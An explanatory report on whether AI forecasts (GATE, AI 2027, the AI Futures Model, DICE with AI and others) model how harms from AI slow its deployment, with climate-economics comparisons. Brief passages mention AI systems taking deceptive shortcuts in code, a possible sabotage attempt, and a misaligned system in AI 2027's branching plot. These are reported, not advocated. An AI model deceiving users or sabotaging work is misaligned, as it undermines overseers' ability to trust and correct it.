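# Should AI forecasts include feedback from AI harms to deployment?

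## What would it mean for an AI forecast to include feedback from harms?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do in future years, how widely people will use them, and when. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these estimates. AI systems also cause harm, such as when a chatbot gives a distressed user dangerous advice, a criminal uses a language model to run a fraud, or a hospital's software misjudges a patient. Such harm may slow the spread of AI because it costs money and people react to it. Forecasters usually project the future of AI first and then discuss the resulting harm separately. A forecast that includes feedback from harms would account for their effect on the projection itself.

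### Capability and deployment

A trajectory forecast projects AI capability or adoption over time. Forecasters make one by polling AI researchers, running markets in which people bet on dates, extending measured trends, or calculating when developers will have enough computing power to match a yardstick such as the human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods for RAND, an American research organisation. Other forecasters write a story instead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates one possible course of events in concrete detail and gives it two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

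Capability means what the best AI systems can do, whether or not anyone has released them. Deployment means how widely people use AI systems, and for what. The dates for the two can be decades apart. One person might predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030, while an economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Sarma and colleagues point out that both may be right, because they are predicting different things.

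Nobody knows how long the gap will be for AI. American factories took two to four decades to turn electric power into higher productivity across whole sectors, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* suggests the gap could be short because a capable enough AI can install itself, do the IT department's work and train the staff, or long because of regulation.

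Most harm from AI comes from its use, and harm also reduces use first. If a hospital drops a faulty diagnostic tool, deployment falls, but the developer's next model may be just as capable. So a forecaster has to say whether they expect harm to affect deployment or capabilities.

### Inside the model or outside it

Economists call a quantity exogenous when the modeller fixes it from outside and endogenous when the model works it out. Suppose a planner wants to forecast next year's delays on a bridge that can carry 4,000 cars an hour. She extends the past trend to 5,000 cars an hour and predicts an hour's delay. The number of cars is exogenous because nothing that happens on the bridge can change it in her forecast. But drivers who face an hour's delay leave earlier, take the train or stay at home. Traffic becomes endogenous if she lets the delay reduce the number of cars and the smaller number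 of cars reduce the delay, until both settle well below her first forecast.

A forecast includes feedback from harms only if its predicted adoption depends on how harmful AI turns out to be. A forecaster can write at length about AI accidents and still predict the same adoption as if there were none. Or suppose a forecaster cuts expected adoption by a tenth each year "for regulation". That includes a reaction, but it isn't feedback, because the cut is the same whether AI turns out harmless or very harmful.

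### The loop

Harm feedback is the effect that harms already caused by AI have on its later deployment or development. The loop starts when more people use AI for more things, which creates more occasions for something to go wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the recent surge in reported AI incidents to wider deployment and use.

Use and harm need not grow at the same rate, though. Total harm is the amount of use multiplied by the harm per use, so it can grow even while harm per use falls. If use triples and harm per use halves, total harm goes up by half. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives a real case, on chatbots and self-harm. It estimates that incidents increased between two periods but that use increased much faster, so that the chatbots became safer per use even as total harm grew. It is unclear whether people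 react to total harm or to harm per use. A newspaper reader probably responds to the number of tragedies, while a firm deciding whether to buy the product might care more about the rate.

Next, the harm has to cause someone a loss or prompt someone to act. Use of the AI then falls or continues in a different form. For example, a company might keep its chatbot but bar children from it, or keep its automated loan decisions but have a clerk check the refusals. In those cases, the feedback lowers the harm per use, and adoption may hardly change.

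*IPCC vocabulary* (2023), a glossary of climate terms, defines a negative feedback as one that weakens the change that caused it and a positive feedback as one that strengthens it. The terms don't mean bad and good. Harm that slows AI is a negative feedback. Harm can also create a positive feedback, for instance if firms hit by AI-assisted hacking buy more AI to defend themselves.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of competing AI providers that already includes a small version of this feedback loop. Incidents occur at a base rate of 20% a round, adjusted for how much a provider spends on safety, and are more likely for providers with a bigger market share. The loss of customer satisfaction from each incident scales with one plus the square of the provider's market share, so a provider with half the market loses 25% more than one with almost none. The weight of an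 incident halves in about two rounds. The simulation omits harms outside these incidents, such as job losses, as well as whistleblowers and regulators who uncover a hidden failure in an audit.

### Costs and reactions

Harm can slow AI in two ways, and they call for different modelling. In the direct cost channel, harm slows AI by destroying output or raising the cost of using it. A firm whose AI agent deletes a customer database loses the data and the days spent rebuilding it, and it would lose them even if no journalist, judge or minister ever heard of the matter. To put this in a forecast, a modeller needs a damage function, a formula that turns a level of AI use into a loss. (The term comes from climate economics, where the formula starts from a level of warming.)

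In the response channel, harm slows AI because people, firms, courts or governments react to it. The modeller also needs a response function, which turns accumulated harm into a slowdown. This is the harder formula to write down because the size of the reaction depends on who suffers, who notices and who is in office, and people may not name the harm they are reacting to. *Protectionism will slow the deployment of AI*, a LessWrong post, sketches such a case. AI automates some kind of professional work, the people who did it are distressed, and political pressure on AI builds up over all sorts of other complaints. The resulting rules slow deployment but don't mention lost jobs.

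People also react to harm that has not happened. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published a new forecast of AI that can replace human AI researchers. In that forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development, because they expect companies to build such a system before they know how to align it, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. If governments took this advice, the forecast would have helped to slow AI without any accumulated harm, and a response function based on past incidents would miss the slowdown. Sarma and colleagues use the term reflexivity for the way forecasts shape what they predict, by drawing in money and talent or by persuading regulators to hurry.

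Strictly, harm feedback covers only reactions to harm that AI has already done. In practice, these mix with reactions to anticipated harm. A city that bans a chatbot after a death in another city is reacting both to that death and to the possibility of another. This mixing matters most for warning shots, which are harmful AI events, short of catastrophe, that might prompt strong action. The damage may be modest, but people react to the larger disaster it seems to foretell, so the reaction can be far out of proportion to the harm.

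### What "X arrives in 2027" can mean

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds, such as "no deliberate slowdown". In an all-things-considered forecast, the forecaster tries to account for every influence, including policy reactions. The same sentence can express either kind of forecast, and a reader often can't tell which.

Let X be some AI milestone. Suppose a forecaster gives X a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. (The numbers are invented.) She thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. Her all-things-considered probability is then

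0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

A forecaster can consistently believe that X will probably arrive in 2027 if governments don't impose a slowdown, but not believe this all things considered, once she accounts for the chance that they will. If they do impose one and 2027 ends without X, her conditional forecast is untested, but she can still score her all-things-considered forecast because it was about the actual world.

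Harm feedback enters her forecast through the 30% chance of a slowdown. If she fixes that figure in advance, the slowdown is exogenous, and her forecast is all-things-considered but contains no feedback. With feedback, the chance of a slowdown depends on how much harm AI has done by then, which depends on how fast it has spread. A slowdown is then most likely in the futures where AI spreads fastest, so those futures lose a larger share of their probability than slower ones.

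For example, in their November update, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world without AI. The condition appears in the text but not in the headline, which puts the "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The condition also doesn't rule out every effect of harm. If accidents drove customers away and cut an AI company's income, progress might slow without anyone deliberately slowing it.

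Three months earlier, in August, the same group had used a stricter condition. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) decided in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that from then on they would forecast what happens if things go as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves no room for either channel. They admitted that they had been unclear until then, since their supplementary material had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns while some of them were explicitly assuming none. They consider the conditional forecast more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Forecasters' records give that choice some support. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that forecasters of AI have done much better on capabilities than on politics, the economy or culture.

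The wording of a forecast can mislead readers about what it includes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each forecaster also gives an "all-things-considered" view, which starts from the group's model and corrects it for factors such as possible errors in the model, shortages of training data and the automation of hardware research. The corrections don't include government action, because the whole exercise assumes that governments don't intervene. The phrase covers only technical factors, so a reader who takes it at face value will think that the forecasters have already allowed for regulation.

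Even the year is ambiguous. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

### Why compare with climate modelling

Climate researchers have faced this choice for decades. An economy emits greenhouse gases, the gases warm the planet, and the warming damages the economy, which may then emit less, or governments may pass laws to cut emissions. Researchers had to decide whether to include this feedback in their models, and to tell readers which they had done. The IPCC (2014), the United Nations' climate science body, describes its baseline scenarios, which contain no climate policy beyond what governments have already adopted or planned, as counterfactuals, not predictions. The World Bank's climate glossary adds that a projection becomes a prediction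 once someone brands it "most likely". Other researchers included the feedback by building integrated assessment models (IAMs), which join an economy to another system, such as the climate, so that each can affect the other. At least one model of AI automation, GATE, is already called an IAM.

The comparison may fail because warming follows from physics, while harm from AI depends on how people design a system and what they use it for. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so a modeller can estimate warming from emissions without considering anyone's intentions. CSET, using reports in the AI Incident Database, finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, and that many of the harms involve simple single-purpose systems. There may therefore be no stable relationship between the amount of AI and the amount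 of damage.

The other difficulty is that AI changes in months, while warming builds up over decades. In August 2026 the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and by November the whole group thought 2027 likely. A lawsuit or statute can easily take longer to finish than AI developers take to replace the system that prompted it, so the reaction to one generation of AI can end up applying to a later one.

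## What do current AI forecasts assume about harms and reactions?

The IPCC states that its baseline scenarios leave out new climate policy. AI forecasters are less consistent. Some explicitly assume that nobody deliberately slows AI, some don't specify whether anyone does, and some ask such broad questions about the future that the answers include every effect of harm. Only one of the main forecasts has a formula in which harm from AI reduces later investment in AI, and the only harm included is global warming.

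### Forecasts from computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain and evolution as reference points. Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in the first 30 years of life. The central figure that later modellers took from the report is 10^36.5, about three trillion times as many. Cotra then forecast when somebody could afford the required computation as chips got cheaper, software improved and budgets grew.

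Cotra's report set aside events that halt research, such as a ban after an accident. An accident could also shrink a developer's training budget by driving away customers, but the report's forecast couldn't include this effect because it assumed a path for budgets.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff" covers the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of the economy's work to doing all of it. Davidson measured the distance between those points in computation and called it the FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Regulation doesn't change the size of this gap. Limiting the supply of chips would slow progress across it, and keeping AI out of courtrooms would delay AI's effects on the economy, but AI would still need the same amount of computation to be able to do a judge's work.

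Both forecasts are now history, though modellers still use their numbers.

### The growth loop in GATE

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, borrows from Cotra and Davidson. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describe it in *GATE* (2025) as an integrated assessment model. It includes a feedback, but that feedback makes AI go faster.

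The model has three modules. The AI development module turns money into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. Money can go to chips or to research into better chips or software. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only with new purchases. Expanding quickly costs disproportionately more because chip factories and their suppliers take time to grow. About 30% of chips wear out each year.

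The automation module turns effective compute into the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. With the default settings, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and the share begins to rise once the largest training run reaches about 10^30.5 operations. From there to full automation at 10^36.5, the share is roughly

share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C − 30.5) / 6

where C is the size of the training run. Halfway along, at 10^33.5, AI can do 55% of tasks. Extra computation while a system runs can also make up for a smaller training run, by a factor of up to about 300. The more computing power is left over for running AI, the more "digital workers" each automated task gets.

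In the macroeconomic module, human and digital workers do tasks, which combine with capital to produce the economy's output. The tasks are complements, so a shortage in one limits how much the others add to output. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, with slightly milder settings than their default, unlimited AI labour for a third of all tasks would raise total output only 2.25-fold, because people would still be doing the other two-thirds at the old pace.

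An imaginary social planner then divides output between consumption now and investment for later, to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Part of the investment buys compute for AI. The compute automates tasks, which raises output, and the higher output pays for more investment.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the loop can push growth above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. With GATE's default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate project, and the economy would grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider that growth figure extremely unlikely and value the model for its qualitative lessons. Epoch AI likewise describes GATE's outputs in its documentation as "conditional forecasts" and does not endorse them as its own predictions.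 The forecasts assume that only computing power and better algorithms improve AI.

### Where harm could enter GATE

GATE has no variable for accidents, fraud, lawsuits or public anger. Some of its parts come close to modeling harm, and they show that a model can include a harm without including anyone's reaction to it.

The closest is waste heat. Computers turn energy into heat, and the Earth can shed only so much of it without warming up. So Erdil and colleagues cap the computing power that the planner can use, with the formula

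usable compute = Q / (Q / L + 1)

where Q is the stock of computing power and L is the limit. When Q is far below L, nearly all of it is usable. When Q equals L, half of it is. They set L at 2 × 10^38 operations a year by assuming that computers may use 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. The model starts with about 10^28 operations a year for running AI, so the limit is some twenty billion times higher and has no effect for a long time. Even then, the heat doesn't damage anything in the model. Extra chips just stop being useful.

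The model's treatment of job loss also comes close to including this feedback. By default, workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks without friction, but a user can instead assume that they never work again. The economy then has fewer people for the tasks that AI can't yet do, so output grows more slowly and less is left to invest in AI. Arguably, harm to workers then slows AI directly, without anybody objecting to it. According to the paper, though, the choice probably makes only a modest difference to growth. The model also doesn't represent how unemployed people vote, so mass unemployment cannot lead to a tax on AI or a limit on where firms may use it.

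GATE does let users add policies of this kind. They can cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation, tax hardware purchases, or change research incentives. But these policies are exogenous, because users choose them before the simulation starts. A user can find out how much a given cap would delay automation, but not whether AI is likely to do enough damage for governments to impose one.

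The paper also lists regulation among the omitted bottlenecks that may be added later, giving the example of rules that stop AI from replacing lawyers or judges. The two-thirds example suggests that such rules could matter a great deal. If a law reserved those two-thirds of tasks for people, output could never rise more than 2.25-fold with the same workers and capital, however good AI became. Real laws would reserve a much smaller share, so the ceiling would be higher.

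People can also react to regulation before it exists. Potlogea and Ho ask why actual investment is so far below the planner's $25 trillion, and they suggest that investors may expect future barriers to adoption or punitive taxes on AI profits, among other possible answers. They don't model this, but another of their experiments may give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. In it, the planner believes there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and developers can't capture all the benefits of their research. Together, these assumptions cut AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%, though the second barely changed it on its own. The planner is responding to a possible technical limit. An investor who feared a legal limit at the same level would have similar reasons to hold back, but might be able to lobby against it.

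In a review of GATE, the model that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub noted that it leaves out harms. GATE has an optional setting for the benefits of AI research that spill over to people who didn't pay for it. Golub points out that harms can spill over too, and lists loss of control of weapons, biological hazards and political instability. The people who decide how much to invest in AI research ignore both kinds of spillover, so Golub doubts that the world does too little of it. He recommends adding taxes and subsidies as an easy next step for anyone extending the model.

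Adding harm to a model with a planner would tend to exaggerate how strongly harm slows AI, because such a model assumes that society always responds sensibly. Suppose AI-assisted hacking destroyed output in proportion to how much AI people used. The planner cares about everyone's consumption, so it would invest less in AI. Competing companies would mostly ignore losses that fell on strangers, unless courts or taxes made them pay. They would slow down only to the extent that the hacking hit them or their customers, or left the economy with less to invest.

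### The AI Futures Project's stories and dates

A written scenario can include any reaction the writer can think of. *AI 2027* splits into two endings when the leading AI company finds evidence that its newest system is misaligned, and the people overseeing it have to decide whether to keep using it. They keep racing in one ending and slow down in the other.

The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues includes a reaction to danger, but people in it react more to harm they fear than to harm AI has done. The reaction also comes from their choice of story. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they finished one ending first, then wrote the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Their stated aim was predictive accuracy, and they don't recommend either course. But a reader can't make the early harms worse and see whether the slowdown becomes more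 likely, as one could with a model.

The scenario was also faster than its authors expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggests thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning they saw roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

In August 2026, the group compared the scenario with what had happened and found that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the predicted speed. Their biggest error was on public attention. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the survey they had chosen to measure how much the public cares about AI showed no increase, although the group thought AI had clearly become a more prominent issue. To predict a slowdown, a forecaster would have to get public attention right, among other things, though one bad measure doesn't show that reactions are unpredictable.

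The group takes its dates from a separate tool, the AI Futures Model. The August forecasts focus on an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Like GATE, the model represents progress as effective compute. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires by extrapolating three measures: the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the leading AI developer's revenue.

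In a simplified version of the calculation, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median forecast was earlier, November 2027. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030.

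None of these steps explicitly includes harm, but harm can still affect the measurements. Halstead suggests that "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether an AI reasons soundly and does what its users want, may become the bottleneck for automated coding, and thinks that such problems have already reduced the speed-up. If programmers have to check an AI's work for careless or deceptive shortcuts, it saves them less time, and the measured speed-up is smaller. The trend includes this direct effect of harm at its current size, but it would miss an increase, such as if a serious sabotage attempt led a company to review every line of AI-written code.

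Revenue could mislead the forecasters in the opposite direction. They assume that revenue depends on capability, and in their data it rises tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. They acknowledge that other things affect revenue too, such as how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. If a scandal made customers lose trust and leave while the models kept improving, extrapolating revenue would give a later date for the Automated Coder, even though the technology was no further off.

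The August forecasts are conditional on AI moving as fast as is technically feasible, so the model leaves out government action. It is now more useful for policy questions, though, because it simulates the training of the leading AI system. The forecasters can reduce the computing power available and see how much longer each milestone takes. As in GATE, the user has to specify the reduction.

The November update uses much newer evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

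They then forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods. The median date was February 2027 among runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

These extrapolations start from the pace of work at Anthropic, which has safety reviews, lawsuits and nervous customers. The 2027 date therefore already reflects how much harms slowed the company in 2026. It leaves out any increase in that effect during 2027, when AI would be far more capable. The stated condition covers only deliberate slowdowns, and the forecast does not estimate other kinds.

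The same group also argues for a slowdown. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a July essay by Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. The group has therefore published dates that assume no slowdown and a separate plan for achieving one, but neither includes a forecast of how likely a slowdown is or how much harm it would take to cause one.

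### Forecasts that take in everything

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make almost the opposite choice. They offer their view partly as a prediction, and it does not assume that nobody slows AI down. They expect adoption to be slow because people, organisations and institutions adapt slowly, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

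One example is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators demand more evidence before hospitals adopt the next tool. The developer then has to run trials, which take years however quickly the underlying models improve.

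Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be deployed slowly, partly because of harm and the fear of harm, so their forecast comes closer to including harm feedback than GATE or the AI Futures Model does. If AI in hospitals turned out to be much safer than they expect, their reasoning would imply faster adoption there. But they give no formula, so a reader can't work out how much faster, or separate the delay caused by past failures from the delay caused by retraining staff and rewriting procedures. Their prediction is also mainly about deployment, so it could hold even if an AI company built a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, although they are sceptical of such rapid leaps.

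The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel takes a still broader approach. Its members answer repeated rounds of questions about AI's progress, adoption and effects. If a question asks what share of working hours people will spend using AI in 2030, the right answer is the actual share that year, which will reflect the effects of any accidents, court rulings and new laws. A careful respondent has to allow for these, so the panel's answers are all-things-considered forecasts even if nobody mentions harm.

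The expert panel's weakness is that each answer is a single number that combines many assumptions. Experts may predict low adoption for different reasons, such as weak technology, heavy regulation or reluctant managers. The panel's organisers could isolate the effect of harm by asking the same question twice, once as it stands and once assuming that an AI accident kills a hundred people in 2028. The difference between the answers would show how strong a reaction the experts expect, though not whether they are right.

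### A damage loop for climate only

The one model with a working damage loop comes from climate economics. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add an AI sector to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. AI makes the economy more productive, and the larger economy and the data centres emit more greenhouse gases. What remains of output after climate damage pays for consumption, ordinary investment and AI investment:

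Y × (1 − D − Λ) = C + I + I_AI

Y is output, D is the share lost to climate damage and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions. The right side contains consumption, ordinary investment and investment in AI. When D rises, there is less to invest, and investing in AI also becomes less rewarding because part of what it produces will be lost to climate damage.

Ye and colleagues run the model for two kinds of AI. The first affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. If governments do little to cut emissions, climate damage reduces the share of output that the planner invests in AI by 0.12 percentage points in 2050, to 1.96%, and by 0.47 points in 2100, to 3.25%. This feedback cuts AI investment by about 6% in 2050 and 13% in 2100. The effect grows slowly, as one would expect from a harm that builds up over decades.

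The second kind of AI transforms the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, and its feedback is much stronger. With weak climate policy, the world warms by 4.2°C by 2100 and the planner invests 5.1% of output in AI. If governments hold warming below 2°C, the planner invests 12.7%.

In this model, strict climate policy therefore leads to more AI investment, even though AI causes emissions. The policy prevents damage that would have made AI less worthwhile, and that gain outweighs the cost of cutting emissions. Policies on other harms could have a similar effect. For example, a law that made AI agents safer might slow their release for a year but lead to more people using them a decade later, if it prevented a disaster that would have driven customers away. A response function in which harm can only lead to less AI would miss this effect.

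In the model, AI also reduces the damage. More AI capital improves weather forecasts and flood warnings, which in the long run could remove up to 42% of the losses from any given amount of warming. Other harms have similar offsets. For example, AI can help people detect fraud as well as commit it.

This model is a poor guide to how quickly harm might slow AI over the next few years. Its only harm is climate damage, it works over decades, and as in GATE a planner chooses the investment. Climate policy is also set by the scenario, so it doesn't become stricter in response to damage. When Ye and colleagues varied their assumptions, the formula linking warming to damage affected all their main results more than anything else did. It is also the part of climate-economy models that economists dispute most.

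### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | What it projects | Treatment of harm | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors (2020) | When someone can afford to train transformative AI | None; budgets follow an assumed path | No event halts research |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | How AI goes from doing some tasks to doing all of them | None in the FLOP gap, which consists of computation | More computation lets AI do more tasks |
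| *GATE* | Automation, investment and economic growth | No harm feedback; a distant heat limit, and optional permanent job loss that lowers output; users set caps and taxes | Only computing power and algorithms improve AI |
| *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues | One possible course of events, mainly capability | Characters react to signs of danger in a branch the authors wrote | None; two endings |
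| AI Futures Model, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Dates of capability milestones | None explicit; some costs of unreliable AI affect the measured speed-up | AI moves as fast as is technically feasible |
| November 2026 update, by Lifland and colleagues | When AI can replace human AI researchers | Includes the drag on Anthropic in 2026, but no growth in it | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
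| Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) | Mainly deployment | Danger and past failures slow adoption; no formula | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Capability, adoption and effects | Implicit in each expert's answer | None; experts predict actual outcomes |
| DICE with AI, by Ye and colleagues | AI investment, growth and warming to 2100 | Climate damage reduces output and AI investment; no other harm | A chosen level of climate policy |

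## How do climate models feed damages back into emissions?

Ye and colleagues built their model of AI and climate on DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus developed around 1990. The US and other governments have used DICE to estimate the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. In DICE, warming damages the economy, which then emits less. Most of the scenarios in the IPCC's reports come from other models, in which warming usually has no effect on economic growth.

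Nordhaus's first climate model, from 1977, had no damage function, according to lecture slides from Georgia Tech. He could use it to find the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide below a chosen limit, but not to choose the limit, because warming had no economic cost in the model.

### DICE step by step

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, present the latest version, DICE-2023. It treats the world as one economy and moves forward five years at a time. In each step, the economy first produces output:

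Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is gross output, the world's total production before climate damage is subtracted. K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers, and A is productivity. With these exponents, 10% more capital raises output by about 3%. Barrage and Nordhaus take future population from the United Nations and future productivity from other economists' estimates, so warming can't change either one in the model.

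Producing the output causes emissions:

E = (σ × Y + land-use emissions) × (1 − μ)

Here σ is the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output, which falls by about 1.5% a year at first as technology improves. The control rate, μ, is the share of emissions that climate policy prevents, and it was about 5% in 2020. A similar formula covers other greenhouse gases, such as methane.

The oceans and the land absorb some of the carbon dioxide emitted, but a smaller share as total emissions grow. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of detailed carbon models in which 30% of a sudden release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air a century later, compared with 70% of a release of 5,000 billion tonnes.

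Each doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air adds the same amount of heating, and with DICE's settings one doubling eventually warms the world by 3 °C. The oceans warm slowly, so only about 1.8 °C of that has appeared by the time a gradual doubling is complete. Much of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide therefore comes decades after someone emits it.

The damage function turns warming into a loss:

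D = a × T²

T is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius, a is a fixed coefficient, and D is the share of output lost. What remains is net output:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − D) × Y

Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions. People consume part of the remaining output, Q, and invest the rest. That investment, plus the capital that hasn't worn out, becomes the next step's capital, K. Greater damage, D, reduces Q, so people invest less, and the economy later has less capital, produces less and emits less.

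For many years the coefficient a was 0.00236. Bolker, Grasselli and Holmes (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis of an integrated climate-economic model*, still use that value as part of a damage function in a model of their own. At 3 °C of warming the loss is

0.00236 × 3² = 0.021

or about 2.1% of output. If the world produced $100 trillion a year, it would lose $2.1 trillion. If people invested a quarter of net output, they would invest about $0.5 trillion less each year than in an undamaged world. Because the formula squares the warming, halving it to 1.5 °C cuts the loss to a quarter, about 0.5%.

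DICE-2023 estimates the share of output lost to warming by multiplying the square of the warming by a coefficient of 0.003467, according to Barrage and Nordhaus's 2023 working paper. The loss is 3.1% of output at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. The 3.1% is the sum of 1.6% from published studies of damage, 1% from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5% that Barrage and Nordhaus add on their own judgement for effects that nobody has reliably measured. They describe the new coefficient as almost twice that of the 2016 version, but it is about one and a half times the 2016 value of 0.00236. Economists dispute both the size of the coefficient and the choice to square the warming.

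### How much a poorer economy cuts emissions

The investment effect is the direct cost channel in DICE. It is weak, partly because DICE calculates emissions from gross output, which is output before damages are subtracted. When a flood ruins a warehouse full of goods, the factory has already emitted the carbon dioxide to make them. This year's damage therefore reduces emissions only in later years.

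A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that warming stays at 3 °C and that people always invest the same share of net output. Over several decades, capital settles at the level where investment just makes up for wear and keeps pace with growth. Investment is proportional to (1 − D) × K^0.3, while the amount needed is proportional to K. Setting the two equal gives

K ∝ (1 − D)^(1/0.7)

Y ∝ (1 − D)^(0.3/0.7)

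When damages (D) are 3.1% of output, capital ends up about 4.4% smaller than it would have been without them, and gross output and industrial emissions are both about 1.3% lower. With the older damage coefficient, emissions fall by 0.9%.

Modellers make much larger errors in other parts of their forecasts. The 2023 working paper compares the original 1992 version of DICE with later data for 2015. Nordhaus had projected industrial emissions of 42.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 16% more than the 36.5 billion in the newest version. His projection for the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air was within 1%. Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of the output projections "a complete disaster". Much of the error in output comes from a change in how they compare currencies, but some comes from economists' changing views about long-run growth. A better growth forecast would have improved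 the 1992 emissions forecast more than a better damage function.

The direct channel could be stronger if damage fell unevenly, rather than taking the same share from everyone as it does in DICE. *Agent-based Integrated Assessment Models* (Naumann-Woleske, 2023) reviews models that simulate many separate firms and households. In one, warming makes disasters more frequent, and each disaster destroys machines or lowers productivity at particular firms. Firms can borrow only up to a limit, so one that loses its machines may be unable to replace them. A later version adds banks, which can fail when their borrowers do. Another model divides damage among households according to their wealth. In that model, greater inequality in capital income pushes more people into poverty, which lowers output and emissions.

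Bolker and colleagues also include firms' debts in their model. Damage reduces what firms can sell, which lowers their profits and therefore their investment. The simulated economy can grow steadily or end in mass unemployment and runaway debt, depending on assumptions such as how much firms charge above their labour costs. In models like this, a small loss can have a large effect. But those results depend on details of finance and pricing that are hard to estimate for the next decade, let alone for 2100.

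### How much an ideal planner cuts emissions

DICE also includes a response to damages. Like GATE, it has a hypothetical planner, but this one also chooses how much to cut emissions in each period. The planner gives future consumption less weight than present consumption.

Cutting emissions has a cost:

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

θ is the share of output that it would cost to eliminate all emissions, about 11% in 2020 and falling to 2.7% by 2100 as clean technology gets cheaper. The exponent makes the early cuts cheap and the last ones expensive. Halving emissions in 2020 would have cost about 1.8% of output, a sixth of the cost of eliminating them. The planner keeps cutting until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the damage that the tonne would do. Economists call this damage the social cost of carbon. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at $50 for a tonne emitted in 2020 if the planner's policy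 is in force, and at $66 if current policies continue, since a tonne does more harm in a hotter world.

The table compares the planner's choice with a baseline in which governments continue their current climate policies.

| | Current policies continue | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of emissions prevented in 2050 | 10% | 39% |
| Share of emissions prevented in 2100 | 22% | 84% |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.6 °C | 2.6 °C |
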